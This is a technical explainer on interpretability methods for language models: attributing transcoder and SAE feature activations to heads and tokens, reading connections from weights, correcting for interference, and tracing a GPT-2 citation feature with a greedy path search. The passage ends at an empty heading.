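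A test with written prompts supports this explanation. The researchers gave the model a sentence ending "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature stayed off. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence, the feature activated. So the feature depends on having an earlier "board" to copy from, not just on whether "board" is likely to come next.

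These percentages differ from the contributions in the worked example. Variance explained measures how closely one contribution follows the changes in a feature's value across many texts. A head that added 2 units every time would explain none of the variance, even though it would be a large part of every activation. To explain an activation on one prompt, we need the contributions on that prompt.

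The attribution also gives all the credit to the copied information. The head attends to "board" because "chalk" came just before it, but the earlier "chalk" gets no credit for directing the attention there. Freezing the attention weights leaves out this kind of influence, which a later section covers.

Other features rely on several heads. One feature in the same layer activates in questions that start with "Which", and three heads each explained more than 10 percent of its variance. Across all heads, "Which" tokens explained more than half of the variance, and over 95 percent for activations above 2. It's useful to keep the full table of heads and source tokens before summing over either, because looking at one head misses much of the contribution, and the totals by head don't show that the heads copy from the same word.

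For a feature of this kind, the split by head and source is exact if the biases are included and the attention weights are treated as fixed. The encoder takes the heads' actual outputs as input, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the split. It does matter whether the feature has a recognisable meaning, and this varies by layer. Kissane and colleagues examined 30 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80 percent interpretable on average, with 97 percent in layer 0 but only 60 percent in layer 8. With so few features, the 95 percent confidence interval for layer 8 is about 41 to 77 percent.

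### Source positions and source words

Attribution by source position identifies where a head read information, but that information may have come from another token. In layer 0, it comes from the token at that position, because the heads read embeddings and no earlier attention layer has moved information between tokens. This makes source attributions in a one-layer model easy to interpret. For the feature that responds to "is" in religious and political text, one head mostly attended to "is" itself, while another contributed through tokens such as "ism", "spirit" and "Plato", so those contributions can be attributed to the words themselves.

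From layer 1 onwards, the residual stream at a token can contain information that heads have copied from earlier tokens. Kissane and colleagues give an example from layer 3 of GPT-2 small, on the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". The attention layer activates one of its features on "She" by reading from "anda", the second token of the first name. The residual stream at that position contains a feature for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda". Other names also end in "anda", so the "Amanda" feature must depend partly on the token before it.

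Similarly, in the citation example, a layer-6 feature for surnames contributes from token 35, the comma after the surname. If an attribution included only the source position, the citation feature would seem to respond to punctuation, when the useful information is about the name.

The gap between position and word can be much wider in later layers. On the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", Kissane and colleagues split the value of a layer-10 feature at the final token by source position:

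| Source position | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| First token (document marker) | −0.27 |
| Dave | 0.11 |
| is | 0.52 |
| friend | 0.31 |
| Six other tokens combined | −0.11 |

The word "is" contributes the most, nearly five times as much as "Dave". But the researchers found a feature in the residual stream at "is" that draws partly on an earlier attention feature for tokens that follow "Dave". They concluded that the model routes information about Dave to the end of the sentence through the position of "is".

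Some information about Dave passes through "is", but the trace doesn't show how much of the 0.52 from "is" it represents. The traced residual-stream feature accounts for only 0.06 of that total, while the SAE's error accounts for 0.13, more than any single feature. The largest contribution to the traced feature comes from an MLP layer, where the method has to stop because it doesn't use transcoders.

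The same caution applies to the invented example, where the contribution of 1.4 from token 2 means that head 1 read something useful at that position. That contribution comes from a dot product of 2.0, which is itself a sum over everything in token 2's residual stream. Tracing one step further back can divide this sum between token 2's own embedding and information from tokens 0 and 1. Until someone does that, the 1.4 is best described as coming from position 2 rather than from the word there.

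*DePass* (2025) instead tracks each input token's contribution through the model. It splits the residual stream at each token into one vector per input token. In a five-token prompt, for example, token 4 has five vectors, which add up to its ordinary residual stream. At a chosen layer, the dot product of each vector with a feature's direction gives a score for the corresponding input token.

This shows directly which words contributed, but it requires more memory. For the 38 tokens of the citation example up to the semicolon, the residual streams at one layer of GPT-2 small contain 29,184 numbers, while the split version contains about 1.1 million. The scores also don't show which heads and intermediate features carried the information.

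Because neurons are nonlinear, keeping the words separate also doesn't settle how to divide credit among them. The method needs a convention for splitting a neuron's output among the words that feed into it, and changing the convention can change a word's score even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

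## Reading connections from the weights, without a prompt

Each contribution in the previous section depended on something from the prompt, such as a feature's activation or a head's attention weight. Removing those factors leaves numbers that depend only on the model's weights. These numbers measure conditional effects, such as how much an earlier feature would add to a later one if the earlier feature had an activation of 1, or what a token would contribute if a head gave it all of its attention.

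### Pullbacks and de-embeddings

The first calculation compares a feature with every feature in an earlier transcoder. Let e′ be the later feature's encoder vector, and let W_dec be the matrix whose columns are the earlier transcoder's decoder vectors. Then

p = W_decᵀ e′

is a list of connection strengths, one for each earlier feature. This is a pullback too, but through a transcoder's decoder instead of a head's OV matrix.

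Sorting this list shows which earlier features could drive the later one, but not what those features respond to. To find out, Dunefsky and colleagues use *de-embedding*, which replaces the decoder matrix with the embedding matrix. For a feature with encoder vector e, the result, W_Eᵀ e, scores every token in the vocabulary by how much its embedding would add directly to the feature. For one layer-0 feature of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. A similar surname feature also appears in the trace of the citation feature.

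Both calculations also work for earlier positions. The pullback through a head, W_OVᵀ e′, is a direction like any other, so one can compare it with decoder vectors or with token embeddings:

| Earlier component | Score from the weights | What the prompt adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token at the current position | W_Eᵀ e′ | Which token is there |
| Feature at the current position | W_decᵀ e′ | The feature's activation |
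| Token at an earlier position, through a head | W_Eᵀ W_OVᵀ e′ | Which token is there, and its attention weight |
| Feature at an earlier position, through a head | W_decᵀ W_OVᵀ e′ | The feature's activation, and the position's attention weight |

Suppose a token scores 5 when de-embedded through a head. Its embedding contributes 2 units on a prompt where the head gives it an attention weight of 0.4, and nothing where the weight is 0.

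### Features in a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, a word can affect a feature through the direct path or through any one of the attention heads, and de-embeddings cover all of these routes. The best worked examples come from the linearization experiments on GELU-1L. Those experiments start with a direction given by the gradient at a strongly activating example, so only the later steps use the weights alone.

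Take the feature that responds to "is" in religious and political text. The researchers de-embedded it along the direct path and through two heads:

- Along the direct path, the top token was "is", followed by other forms of "to be".
- Through head 0, the top tokens were again forms of "to be", such as "be", "was" and "been".
- Through head 4, they included "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death", "Divine" and "urrection" (the end of "resurrection").

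This agrees with the previous section's attributions on individual prompts, and the de-embedding adds many words that those prompts didn't contain. The researchers suggested that features for a word in a particular context may generally work this way, with the direct path responding to the word and a few heads collecting related words from the context. However, the tokens listed for head 4 are religious or philosophical, so they don't explain why the feature also activates in political text.

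Weights can also show responses missing from a feature's top examples. In its top examples, one GELU-1L feature activates on `('`, an opening parenthesis and quotation mark in Python code. The direct-path de-embedding ranked `('` first, but the top tokens also included ह, a letter used in Hindi. When the researchers put ह in a test prompt, the feature responded to it too, though less strongly than to `('`, as measured before the bias and ReLU. A list of top examples would probably miss this even if the feature responded to ह every time, because the list contains only the strongest activations.

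The same feature shows how de-embeddings can mislead. Many of the top tokens through head 3 were closing brackets, which makes sense for a feature that detects code. But the top token was "Illustration", which had no visible effect on the feature in the researchers' initial tests. The linear approximation of the MLP may have produced the high score, or head 3 may never attend to that word from `('`. The researchers didn't check which tokens the head attends to.

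Attention does explain a similar mismatch for head 0. A plain quotation mark had a high de-embedding score through this head but contributed little on a test prompt. Its attention score before the softmax was 51.15, compared with 63.86 for the token `':`, so the head attended mostly to the latter.

A third GELU-1L feature gave a more confusing result. It activates on "is" after "it", especially when punctuation comes before "it". Through head 0, the three top tokens were all variants of "it", as one would hope. Through head 1, none of the top 20 tokens seemed related to the feature, so the researchers tried two of them in prompts:

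| Prompt | Feature's activation on "is" |
| --- | --- |
| . It is | 1.903 |
| It is | 1.820 |
| , it is | 1.733 |
| undes it is | 1.626 |
| stitial it is | 1.521 |
| then it is | 1.390 |

The odd tokens "undes" and "stitial" raise the activation more than an ordinary word like "then", so head 1's list isn't just noise. But a comma raises it more than either of them. The full stop also raises it, although it ranks only 9,097th on head 1's list. Changing a word can change the copied information, the attention weights and the slopes of the MLP's neurons, and the de-embedding leaves out the last two.

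How LayerNorm is treated matters here too. With LayerNorm frozen, the feature's direct-path de-embedding ranked "is" first and "are" second. Differentiating through LayerNorm instead made most of the top tokens uninterpretable.

### De-embedding features in later layers

A deeper model has more paths from a token to a feature, and the direct path may not be the most informative. For the Python dictionary feature in GELU-2L, the top ten tokens from the direct-path de-embedding were uninterpretable, including "inex" and "immer". The quotation mark that activates the feature ranked 159th out of 48,262. Averaging the gradient over the top 100 examples raised it only to 87th.

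The researchers then traced the path that runs through the first MLP layer to the second. Now the top tokens included `="` and `':'`, which also introduce a value after a key. The expected quotation mark still ranked only 102nd, so this path gave a better idea of the feature's meaning but didn't identify the exact token.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often such token lists are coherent at each depth. They studied SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they compared the encoder vector with the embedding matrix (a de-embedding) and the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix, which shows which next tokens the feature promotes. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

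In Llama, the pass rate for de-embeddings was very high in the first layers, fell quickly, and was negligible after the first third of the model. The pass rate for promoted tokens started near zero and rose to more than 50 percent in the last layer. In the Gemma models, both pass rates were high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. The pass rate for promoted tokens averaged 24 percent over all layers in the smaller Gemma model and 26 percent in the larger one.

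The difference probably comes from the embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, while Llama has a separate matrix for each. The encoder and decoder vectors of the Gemma SAEs are also closely aligned. A coherent de-embedding in a late Gemma layer may therefore list the tokens that the feature predicts rather than those that activate it.

The percentages depend on the researchers' cutoffs, which they set at the median of one calibration layer. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it changed little when they moved the cutoffs between the 40th and 60th percentiles (rank correlations of at least 0.878). When a language model judged the token lists without access to the labels, its judgments mostly matched the labels (average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

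Liu and Deng also tested the promoted tokens by ablation. They set a feature's activation to zero and measured the change in the score of its top token. Removing a coherent feature had a larger effect than removing one that had failed the coherence test in 88 to 100 percent of comparisons. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. Liu and Deng acknowledge, however, that removing a feature tests what it writes and can't confirm a de-embedding, which concerns what it reads.

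For a feature in a middle or late layer, it makes sense to first take its pullback to layer-0 features and then de-embed those. Layer-0 features respond to single tokens more often than later features do, because little information has moved between positions by that point.

### The greater-than task

The greater-than task tests this two-step approach on an attention head deep in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. Earlier research had found that the layer-10 MLP is important for the task.

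Dunefsky and colleagues first traced one prompt. The trace gave high attributions to layer-10 features, which received much of their input through head 1 of layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and looked at the layer-10 features whose activations varied most.

For each of these features, they calculated the connection to every layer-0 feature through the head:

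connection = dᵢ · (W_OVᵀ eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of layer-0 feature i, and eⱼ is the encoder vector of layer-10 feature j. The strongest connections came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers used prompts to choose the head and the layer-10 features, so they wouldn't have found this circuit from the weights alone.

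They also used the weights to estimate how strongly each number would activate a layer-10 feature. They took the ten layer-0 features most strongly connected to it, multiplied each one's de-embedding score for the number by its connection strength, and summed the products. This leaves out the layer-0 ReLU, so a number that would merely leave a layer-0 feature inactive can lower the total. The estimates still matched the layer-10 features' outputs well, and were highest for the starting years whose successors a feature boosts.

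The researchers then tested whether transcoder features describe this computation more compactly than neurons do. They ranked the 100 features and the 100 neurons in layer 10 with the highest variance over the prompts. They kept the top k of each, set the rest to zero, and measured the model's performance for every k from 1 to 100. The measure was

Σ (y′ > y) p(y′) − Σ (y′ ≤ y) p(y′)

averaged over the 100 prompts, where y is the starting year and p(y′) is the probability of year y′ among the two-digit tokens. A score of 1 means that all of the probability is on later years.

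A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and with fewer than 24 components, features did better than neurons. The comparison may slightly favor the features, because setting neurons to zero also removes their average output, whereas a transcoder can keep some of that average in its constant term.

Performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature, tc10[5315]. This feature boosts all two-digit years about equally, and the researchers suggest this might explain the drop. An equal boost can't be the whole explanation, since adding the same amount to every year's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Either the boost is uneven enough to favor the wrong years, or the feature acts indirectly, for example by increasing the residual stream's norm so that the final LayerNorm shrinks the effects of the useful features.

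### Strong connections that the model never uses

Selecting features that varied over the 100 prompts also helped by excluding features that play no part in the task. Without such a selection, many strong connections in the weights are irrelevant because the two features they connect are never active on the same token.

Such connections are hard to avoid. A transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features but writes to a space with only 768 dimensions, so its decoder vectors can't all be perpendicular to a given encoder vector. Even if the directions were random, the absolute cosine similarity between two of them would typically be about 0.04, and the highest of 24,576 would be around 0.15. If a feature for surnames and a feature for Python brackets overlap by accident but never activate together, the overlap does no harm, so there is no training pressure to remove it. Ameisen and colleagues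 call this *interference*.

Ranking by weights can do little to narrow the list of candidate features, as with the Python feature in GELU-2L. The researchers had hoped to express it in terms of a few first-layer features, but 512 of the 16,384 had connections more than two standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put about 370 there, so this cutoff hardly separates the meaningful connections from the rest. The feature with the strongest connection did activate on similar text, but the two features often differed in which examples activated them strongly. Another of the top features activated on a token that displayed as gibberish. Since this model had no transcoders, errors in the linear approximation may have contributed to these unclear results.

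Even a meaningful connection may be irrelevant on a given prompt. For the layer-6 surname feature in GPT-2 small, layer-0 features 16382 and 5468 had the strongest connections in the weights, but on one input, features 23899, 16267 and 4328 contributed the most. The rankings differ because the first is based on which features could activate the surname feature, and the second on which ones did so on that input.

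One way to measure the gap is to compare the two rankings over many texts. The 2024 paper on GPT-2 transcoders ranked earlier features by connection strength and again by average attribution over a dataset, then calculated what fraction of the top k features appeared in both lists, for every k from 1 to 100. If the rankings were unrelated, the two top-100 lists, each drawn from 24,576 features, would share fewer than one feature on average, so even a modest overlap would mean that the weights carry useful information. But the comparison covered only two later features, one in layer 5 and one in layer 8, which is too few to show how far the weights can be trusted in general.

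### Correcting for interference

Ameisen and colleagues use averages like these to correct the weights themselves. Their example is a feature in their 18-layer research model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers multiplied each connection by a measure of how active the two features are together:

corrected strength = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

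V is the connection strength from the weights, a_source and a_target are the two activations, and E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted towards tokens where the target is strongly active. The result is called *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA.

If a connection has a strength of 0.9 but its two features are never active together, its corrected strength is 0. A connection with a strength of 0.2 has a corrected strength of 1 if the weighted average of the source is 5. For the game feature, the correction removed many unrelated features from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee.

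The correction can also overshoot. With a connection strength of 0.01 and a weighted average of 60, the corrected strength is 0.6, almost entirely because the source is so active. Ameisen and colleagues saw many connections with tiny weights and high corrected strengths. TWERA therefore changes which connections look important, in addition to removing interference.

The correction also understates inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the corrected strength is close to zero even though the connection has a large effect.

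Their other solution is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense without correction. Features for the numbers being added connected to features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and these connected to features for properties of the sum. In the 18-layer model, the same approach left 2,931 features. Restricting the domain probably also explains some of the success of the greater-than analysis, where the researchers chose features by their behaviour on 100 closely related prompts.

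TWERA covers only connections within one token position. A connection from an earlier token can also go unused if the attention head never attends to that token when the later feature is active.

Liu and Deng also read part of the QK circuit from the weights. They multiplied each SAE feature's decoder vector by the matrices that the next layer's heads use to compute attention scores. This identified features that should strongly attract attention to their own position. Removing such a feature changed attention to its position more than removing a matched comparison feature did in 88 to 98 percent of pairs, and the median change was 9 to 37 times as large. The calculation covers only a feature's effect on the next layer and ignores the rest of the residual stream at both positions, which also affects attention.

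## Following paths backward with a greedy search

Splitting one activation identifies only the components that feed the target feature directly. In the invented example, feature A supplied 1.8 of the target's 3.0 units, and head 1 supplied 1.4 by reading from token 2. To find out what activated A, or what head 1 read at token 2, we have to split those contributions too. Dunefsky and colleagues repeat the split, keeping only a fixed number of the largest contributions after each step. This search is *greedy*, meaning that it takes what looks best at each step and never returns to what it dropped.

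### Carrying a direction backward

The recursive part of the method comes from an earlier paper. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, start from the model's output instead of a feature. One of their examples is the difference between the model's scores for "she" and "he" as the next token. Let n be a list with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token. Leaving aside the final LayerNorm, the difference is

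n · W_U x = (W_Uᵀ n) · x

where x is the final residual stream. So W_Uᵀ n is a direction in the residual stream, and the dot product with it measures how strongly the model favours "she" over "he". Multiplying this direction by a head's transposed OV matrix gives the matching direction in the stream that the head reads. Multiplying again by the transposed matrix of an earlier head extends the path by another step, and so on back to the embeddings.

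Dunefsky and Cohan approximated MLP layers using the gradient at a chosen input, which has the problems described in the section on linearization. Transcoders remove the need for this approximation.

The general rule is that the direction has to change at every component, because the old direction applies to the component's output and we now want to split its input. Suppose the path has reached a component with input x and attribution a. The new direction f should satisfy

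f · x = a

Then the dot product of f with any earlier component's output gives that component's contribution along this path. If f′ is the direction before the step, the new direction is

- through transcoder feature i: f = (f′ · dᵢ) eᵢ
- through a head reading from token s: f = A(t,s) W_OVᵀ f′

The first formula is the feature's encoder vector multiplied by its connection strength. The second is the pullback from the earlier sections multiplied by the attention weight, which the method treats as constant.

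For a transcoder feature, the rule holds except for a bias term. Feature A has an activation of 2.0 and a connection strength of 0.9, so it contributes 1.8 units. Suppose its activation is the sum of 2.3 from its input and −0.3 from its encoder bias. The new direction then contributes 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07 units, and the bias, which is an endpoint, contributes 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27, which add up to 1.8.

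Each step also multiplies the direction by the LayerNorm constant for that layer and token. Dunefsky and colleagues justify treating LayerNorm as a constant by citing Dunefsky and Cohan, who computed directions for tasks such as predicting pronouns and detecting programming languages. The directions they got by differentiating through LayerNorm had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with those they got by ignoring it. Dunefsky and Cohan also proved that for a random direction in 768 dimensions, the expected angle between the two versions is less than about 4 degrees.

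This supports freezing LayerNorm less than it seems to. Differentiating through LayerNorm removes only the component of a direction that lies along the residual stream. A random direction in such a high-dimensional space has almost no component along it, but an active feature's direction may have a substantial one. The better reason to freeze LayerNorm, given earlier, is that the contributions then add up to the activation.

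### The same numbers from a gradient

Dunefsky and colleagues note that their method computes *input-times-gradient*, a standard attribution technique that multiplies a component's output by the gradient of the target with respect to that output. This follows from the two formulas above. While a transcoder feature is active, its ReLU has a slope of 1, so the gradient of its contribution with respect to its input is (f′ · dᵢ) eᵢ. For a head with frozen attention weights, the gradient is A(t,s) W_OVᵀ f′. Carrying a direction backward therefore applies the chain rule to a model whose MLPs are transcoders and whose attention weights and LayerNorm constants are fixed.

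The gradients in the linearization experiments were less reliable because the neurons' slopes changed continuously with the input. Here the slope is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest, so the approximation is exact as long as the same features stay active.

An ordinary backward pass adds up the contributions of every path between a component and the target. The search keeps the paths separate, so we can see that information about a year reached the semicolon through one particular head. Keeping them separate takes a lot of computation because there are trillions of paths.

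### The search step by step

The search takes a prompt, a target feature with its layer and token, the number N of paths to keep, and the number L of rounds to run. It first runs the model once on the prompt and saves the residual streams, attention weights and transcoder activations. The list of paths starts with one path that contains only the target.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every path on the list, take the current direction f at its earliest component, and note that component's layer and token t.
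2. Score every possible extension. A transcoder feature in an earlier layer at token t scores zᵢ (f · dᵢ). A head reading from token s scores A(t,s) (W_OVᵀ f) · xₛ. The embedding at token t scores its dot product with f.
3. For each path, keep the N extensions with the highest scores.
4. Pool the extensions of all the paths and keep the N highest overall.
5. Save these N paths, and use them as the list for the next round.

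A path's score is the attribution of its earliest component, not a sum along the path. It measures how many units of the target's activation come from that component through exactly that path.

The selection within each path in step 3 saves memory without changing the result, because any extension among the N highest overall is also among the N highest of its own path. The overall selection does limit the search, and because it ranks by signed value, it discards inhibitory contributions along with small ones.

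A path that reaches an embedding is finished. It remains in the output because the search saves the paths from every round.

The greedy search computes far fewer scores than a full listing of paths would. For the citation feature, one split covers 196,608 earlier transcoder features, 4,104 combinations of head and source token, and one embedding. With N = 10 and L = 5, the search splits the target once and then at most ten paths in each of four more rounds, for at most 41 splits and about 8 million scores. Most of these scores are zero because most features are inactive. A full listing would require scoring far more than the 2.7 trillion paths estimated in the opening section, because that estimate counted each MLP layer as a single component and ignored the choice of source tokens.

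### Heads in the same layer

Anyone implementing the search from the paper's printed listing should change the condition that limits it to heads in layers strictly below the current one. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP in the same layer, so layer-8 heads can feed a layer-8 feature. The strict condition leaves out 12 of the 108 heads that can affect the citation feature directly.

The paper's own case studies do include these heads. One case study follows a path from attn8[5]@62 (head 5 of layer 8, reading from token 62) to tc8[479] (feature 479 of the layer-8 transcoder). The head had an attribution of 8.1 on a prompt where the feature's activation was above 10, so leaving it out would have removed a large part of the explanation.

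Lorenzo Ruggeri's 2025 walkthrough of the algorithm includes a trace that also depends on same-layer heads. He trained a two-layer model on short fairy tales and traced a layer-1 feature that activates on "a" in "Once upon a". The search led to a layer-0 feature at the same token, then followed two heads back, one to "Once" and the other to "upon". Only layer-0 heads come before a layer-0 MLP, so the strict condition would have excluded both heads and ended the paths at "a".

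The strict condition is correct when the current direction comes from a head, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. It is also correct for the Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel.

The listing has a smaller error in the attention formula, where it takes the residual stream at the reading token from the wrong layer. Using the attention weights saved from the forward pass avoids this error.

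### A second step in the worked example

With N = 2, the first round of the invented example keeps feature A and head 1's contribution from token 2. It drops the current token's embedding (0.6), head 1's contribution from token 3 (0.1) and head 2's contribution from token 1 (−0.4).

The second round splits both of them:

| Path so far | Next component back | Contribution | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
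| Feature A at token 4 | Embedding of token 4 | 1.35 | Yes |
| Feature A at token 4 | Head reading token 3 | 0.72 | No |
| Feature A at token 4 | Bias of feature A | −0.27 | Endpoint |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | Feature B at token 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | Embedding of token 2 | 0.30 | No |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | Head reading token 1 | 0.20 | No |

The three rows for A come from splitting A's activation of 2.0 into 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, then multiplying each part by the connection strength of 0.9. They add up to 1.8, and the three rows for head 1 add up to 1.4.

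After we split A, earlier tokens contribute almost as much as the current token. After one step, the current token seemed to contribute 2.4 units and earlier tokens 1.1, but 0.72 units of A's contribution came from token 3 through a head. When we count those units as coming from token 3, the current token's embedding contributes 0.6 + 1.35 = 1.95, earlier positions contribute 1.1 + 0.72 = 1.82, and the biases subtract 0.77. The total is still 3.0.

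Of head 1's 1.4 units, only 0.3 come directly from the embedding of the word at token 2, while 0.9 come from feature B. B might respond to that word alone, or it might carry information from tokens 0 and 1. A third round would split only B, because the path to the current token's embedding can't go any further back.

### Merging paths into a graph

After two rounds, the search has saved four paths:

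- target ← feature A: 1.8
- target ← head 1 reading token 2: 1.4
- target ← feature A ← embedding of token 4: 1.35
- target ← head 1 reading token 2 ← feature B: 0.9

A graph is easier to read, since many paths share components. However, adding up a component's attribution over all the paths that contain it would count it more than once. Feature A appears in two of the paths above, so it would get 3.6 units, more than the target's whole activation.

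Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this by counting each distinct beginning of a path once. Two saved paths begin with "Target ← feature A", but the program adds the 1.8 units to A only the first time that beginning appears. The same rule applies to the edges between components.

A component can still receive credit more than once if it acts through different paths. With N = 3, the first round would also keep the direct path from the current token's embedding, which contributes 0.6 units. Two paths would then lead back to that embedding, one direct and one through A, and the graph would correctly credit it with 0.6 + 1.35 = 1.95 units.

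If the graph contained every path and every bias, and the transcoders made no errors, each component's attribution would equal the sum of its incoming edges. To make the sums match in a pruned graph, Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding *error nodes*, which hold both the transcoder error and the contributions that the search dropped. In the example, A would need an error node of 0.45, head 1 would need one of 0.5, and the target would need one of −0.2, which is the sum of 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.5. Because a small error node can result from larger contributions that cancel out, it helps to record positive and negative remainders separately.

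Merging also affects features and heads differently. Whichever path leads to a transcoder feature, the new direction is a multiple of that feature's encoder vector, so the feature's inputs always contribute in the same proportions. A head's direction, however, depends on what comes after it in the path. The same head reading the same token might pass a surname to one later feature and a year to another, and a merged graph shows both in a single node. When a head is important, it's better to examine the individual paths through it.

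### Choosing N and L

L limits how far back the search can go. For the citation feature, the longest possible path passes through nine attention layers and eight transcoders before it reaches an embedding, so 18 rounds are always enough. Useful paths are usually much shorter. A path from the semicolon feature through a head, a layer-6 feature and a layer-0 feature to an embedding takes four rounds. The search can usually stop one round earlier, at the layer-0 feature, because that feature's de-embedding shows which token activates it.

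Increasing L never changes the results of earlier rounds, so the choice of L isn't critical. One can run the search until the new paths contribute very little or nearly all of them have ended in embeddings.

Choosing N needs more care, because dropping a contribution in one round also drops everything upstream of it. In the example, the two paths kept in the first round cover 3.2 of the 3.9 positive units, or 82 percent. The two kept in the second round cover 2.25 of the 3.47 positive units among that round's candidates, or 65 percent. These percentages are more informative than N itself, because a feature that depends on one strong input may need only a few paths, while a feature that collects small contributions from thirty words needs many more. If coverage falls sharply between rounds, N is probably too small.

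It also helps to double N and compare the lists of source tokens. If the same tokens appear with similar attributions, the result is reasonably stable. A search with a larger N can still drop paths that a smaller one kept, because each additional path brings new extensions that may rank above them.

### Looking for context

A search may return only paths from the current token, even when earlier tokens matter. For example, a feature that responds to a semicolon may have several strong paths from that semicolon, through different layer-0 features and intermediate layers. If N is 5 and five such paths rank highest, the output includes no paths from earlier tokens.

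When the question is about context, it makes sense to filter out the current-token paths. The filter has to run before pruning, because it can't restore paths that pruning has already dropped. It should remove only paths that can no longer reach an earlier token. In the worked example, filtering out feature A in the first round because it is at the current token would also remove the 0.72 units that A receives from token 3.

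A safer search keeps two lists, one for paths that have crossed to an earlier token and one for paths that haven't. It would then rank the path worth 0.72 units against the 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 from head 1, instead of against the 1.35 from the current token's embedding. If the first list had room for two paths, the 0.72 path would stay on it.

A filtered list always has a top entry, however small its contribution, so its figures need comparing with the unfiltered ones. Dunefsky and colleagues made this comparison for tc8[1447], a feature that turned out to respond to the word "All". Its strongest contextual path contributed only 0.23 units, while a feature at the current token contributed 3.5. They rightly concluded that context probably mattered little.

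### Tracing the citation feature

The citation feature, tc8[355], was one of several features that Dunefsky and colleagues selected at random and tried to explain without seeing any text that activates them. They could refer to prompts and tokens only by number, but could look at activations, traces and anything computed from the weights, including de-embeddings. These *blind case studies* were meant to avoid confirmation bias, since a researcher who has already seen a page of citations may look only for paths that fit citations.

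They ran the model on 12,800 prompts and found 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. They chose prompt 5701, where the activation at token 37 was 11.91, and ran the greedy search. It led to token 37 itself and to several earlier tokens. The text column below shows what the researchers couldn't see at the time:

| Token | Text | Component found | What the component responds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
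| 31 | ( | tc0[10109] | Open parentheses |
| 32 | P | tc0[12584] | "P" |
| 34 | ck | tc0[7659] | "ck" |
| 35 | , | tc6[21046] | Surnames |
| 36 | 1969 | tc0[13196] | Years such as 1966, 1967, 1971 and 1973 |
| 37 | ; | tc0[16632], tc0[9188], tc6[11831] | Semicolons |

The current token was the easiest to identify. Both layer-0 features de-embedded to variants of a semicolon, such as `;`, `';` and `%;`. The layer-6 feature tc6[11831] also contributed strongly, and the researchers found from the weights that the same two semicolon features had the strongest connections to it. They concluded that token 37 was a semicolon.

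The year came from token 36 through attn5[6]. The paper's appendix also lists the year feature among those acting through attn7[7]@35, but this can't be literally correct. Attention reads only the current and earlier tokens, so nothing at token 35 can contain information from token 36. A later remark in the same appendix gives attn5[6] as the route.

The surname took more work. Head attn7[7] read from token 35, where tc6[21046] was active. To identify this feature, the researchers de-embedded the two layer-0 features most strongly connected to it in the weights. The top tokens for tc0[16382] were pieces of Eastern European surnames, and those for tc0[5468] were English surnames such as "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston". The researchers also carried the target's direction back through attn7[7] and then through head 1 of layer 0, and again found pieces of surnames.

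From this they decided that token 35 was probably part of a surname. It was actually the comma after "Poeck", and the surname information had moved there from the tokens before it. They had correctly inferred a surname but placed it at the wrong token, the same confusion as in the "Dave" example from the section on attribution. The mistake did little harm here because the feature at token 35 did represent a surname.

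The parenthesis at token 31 completed the pattern: an open parenthesis, something unidentified, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations.

The layer-0 features revealed more of the text than the rules might suggest. The de-embeddings for tokens 32 and 34 are the actual pieces of "Poeck", so the researchers were partly reading the prompt in another form. The trace was still useful because it picked out the few tokens that contributed, and the surname feature was in layer 6. But the paper describes the contributions without giving the size of each one, so readers can't compare them with the total of 11.91.

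#### A second prompt

To check the guess, the researchers traced prompt 6063, where the feature was active on token 47. The semicolon feature tc0[9188] again had one of the highest attributions. They already had an explanation for it, so they excluded paths containing it. The remaining paths led to tc0[10109]@39, the same parenthesis feature as before, and to tc0[21019]@46, which de-embedded to 1981, 1982 and 1983.

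The two prompts therefore share a parenthesis, a year just before the target and a semicolon. But their year features differ, probably because each feature covers a different range of years. The year information also travelled through different heads, attn5[6] on the first prompt and attn2[9] on the second.

On the second prompt, the researchers found that attn5[6] was reading from token 11, well before the citation. Two of the features it led to responded to closing parentheses, and a third, tc0[4205], had "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" (an academic publisher) among its top tokens. The third feature's contribution was small but consistent with an academic context. These findings show that attn5[6] isn't simply a head for years, so a label based on one prompt would have been wrong.

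#### What the feature responds to

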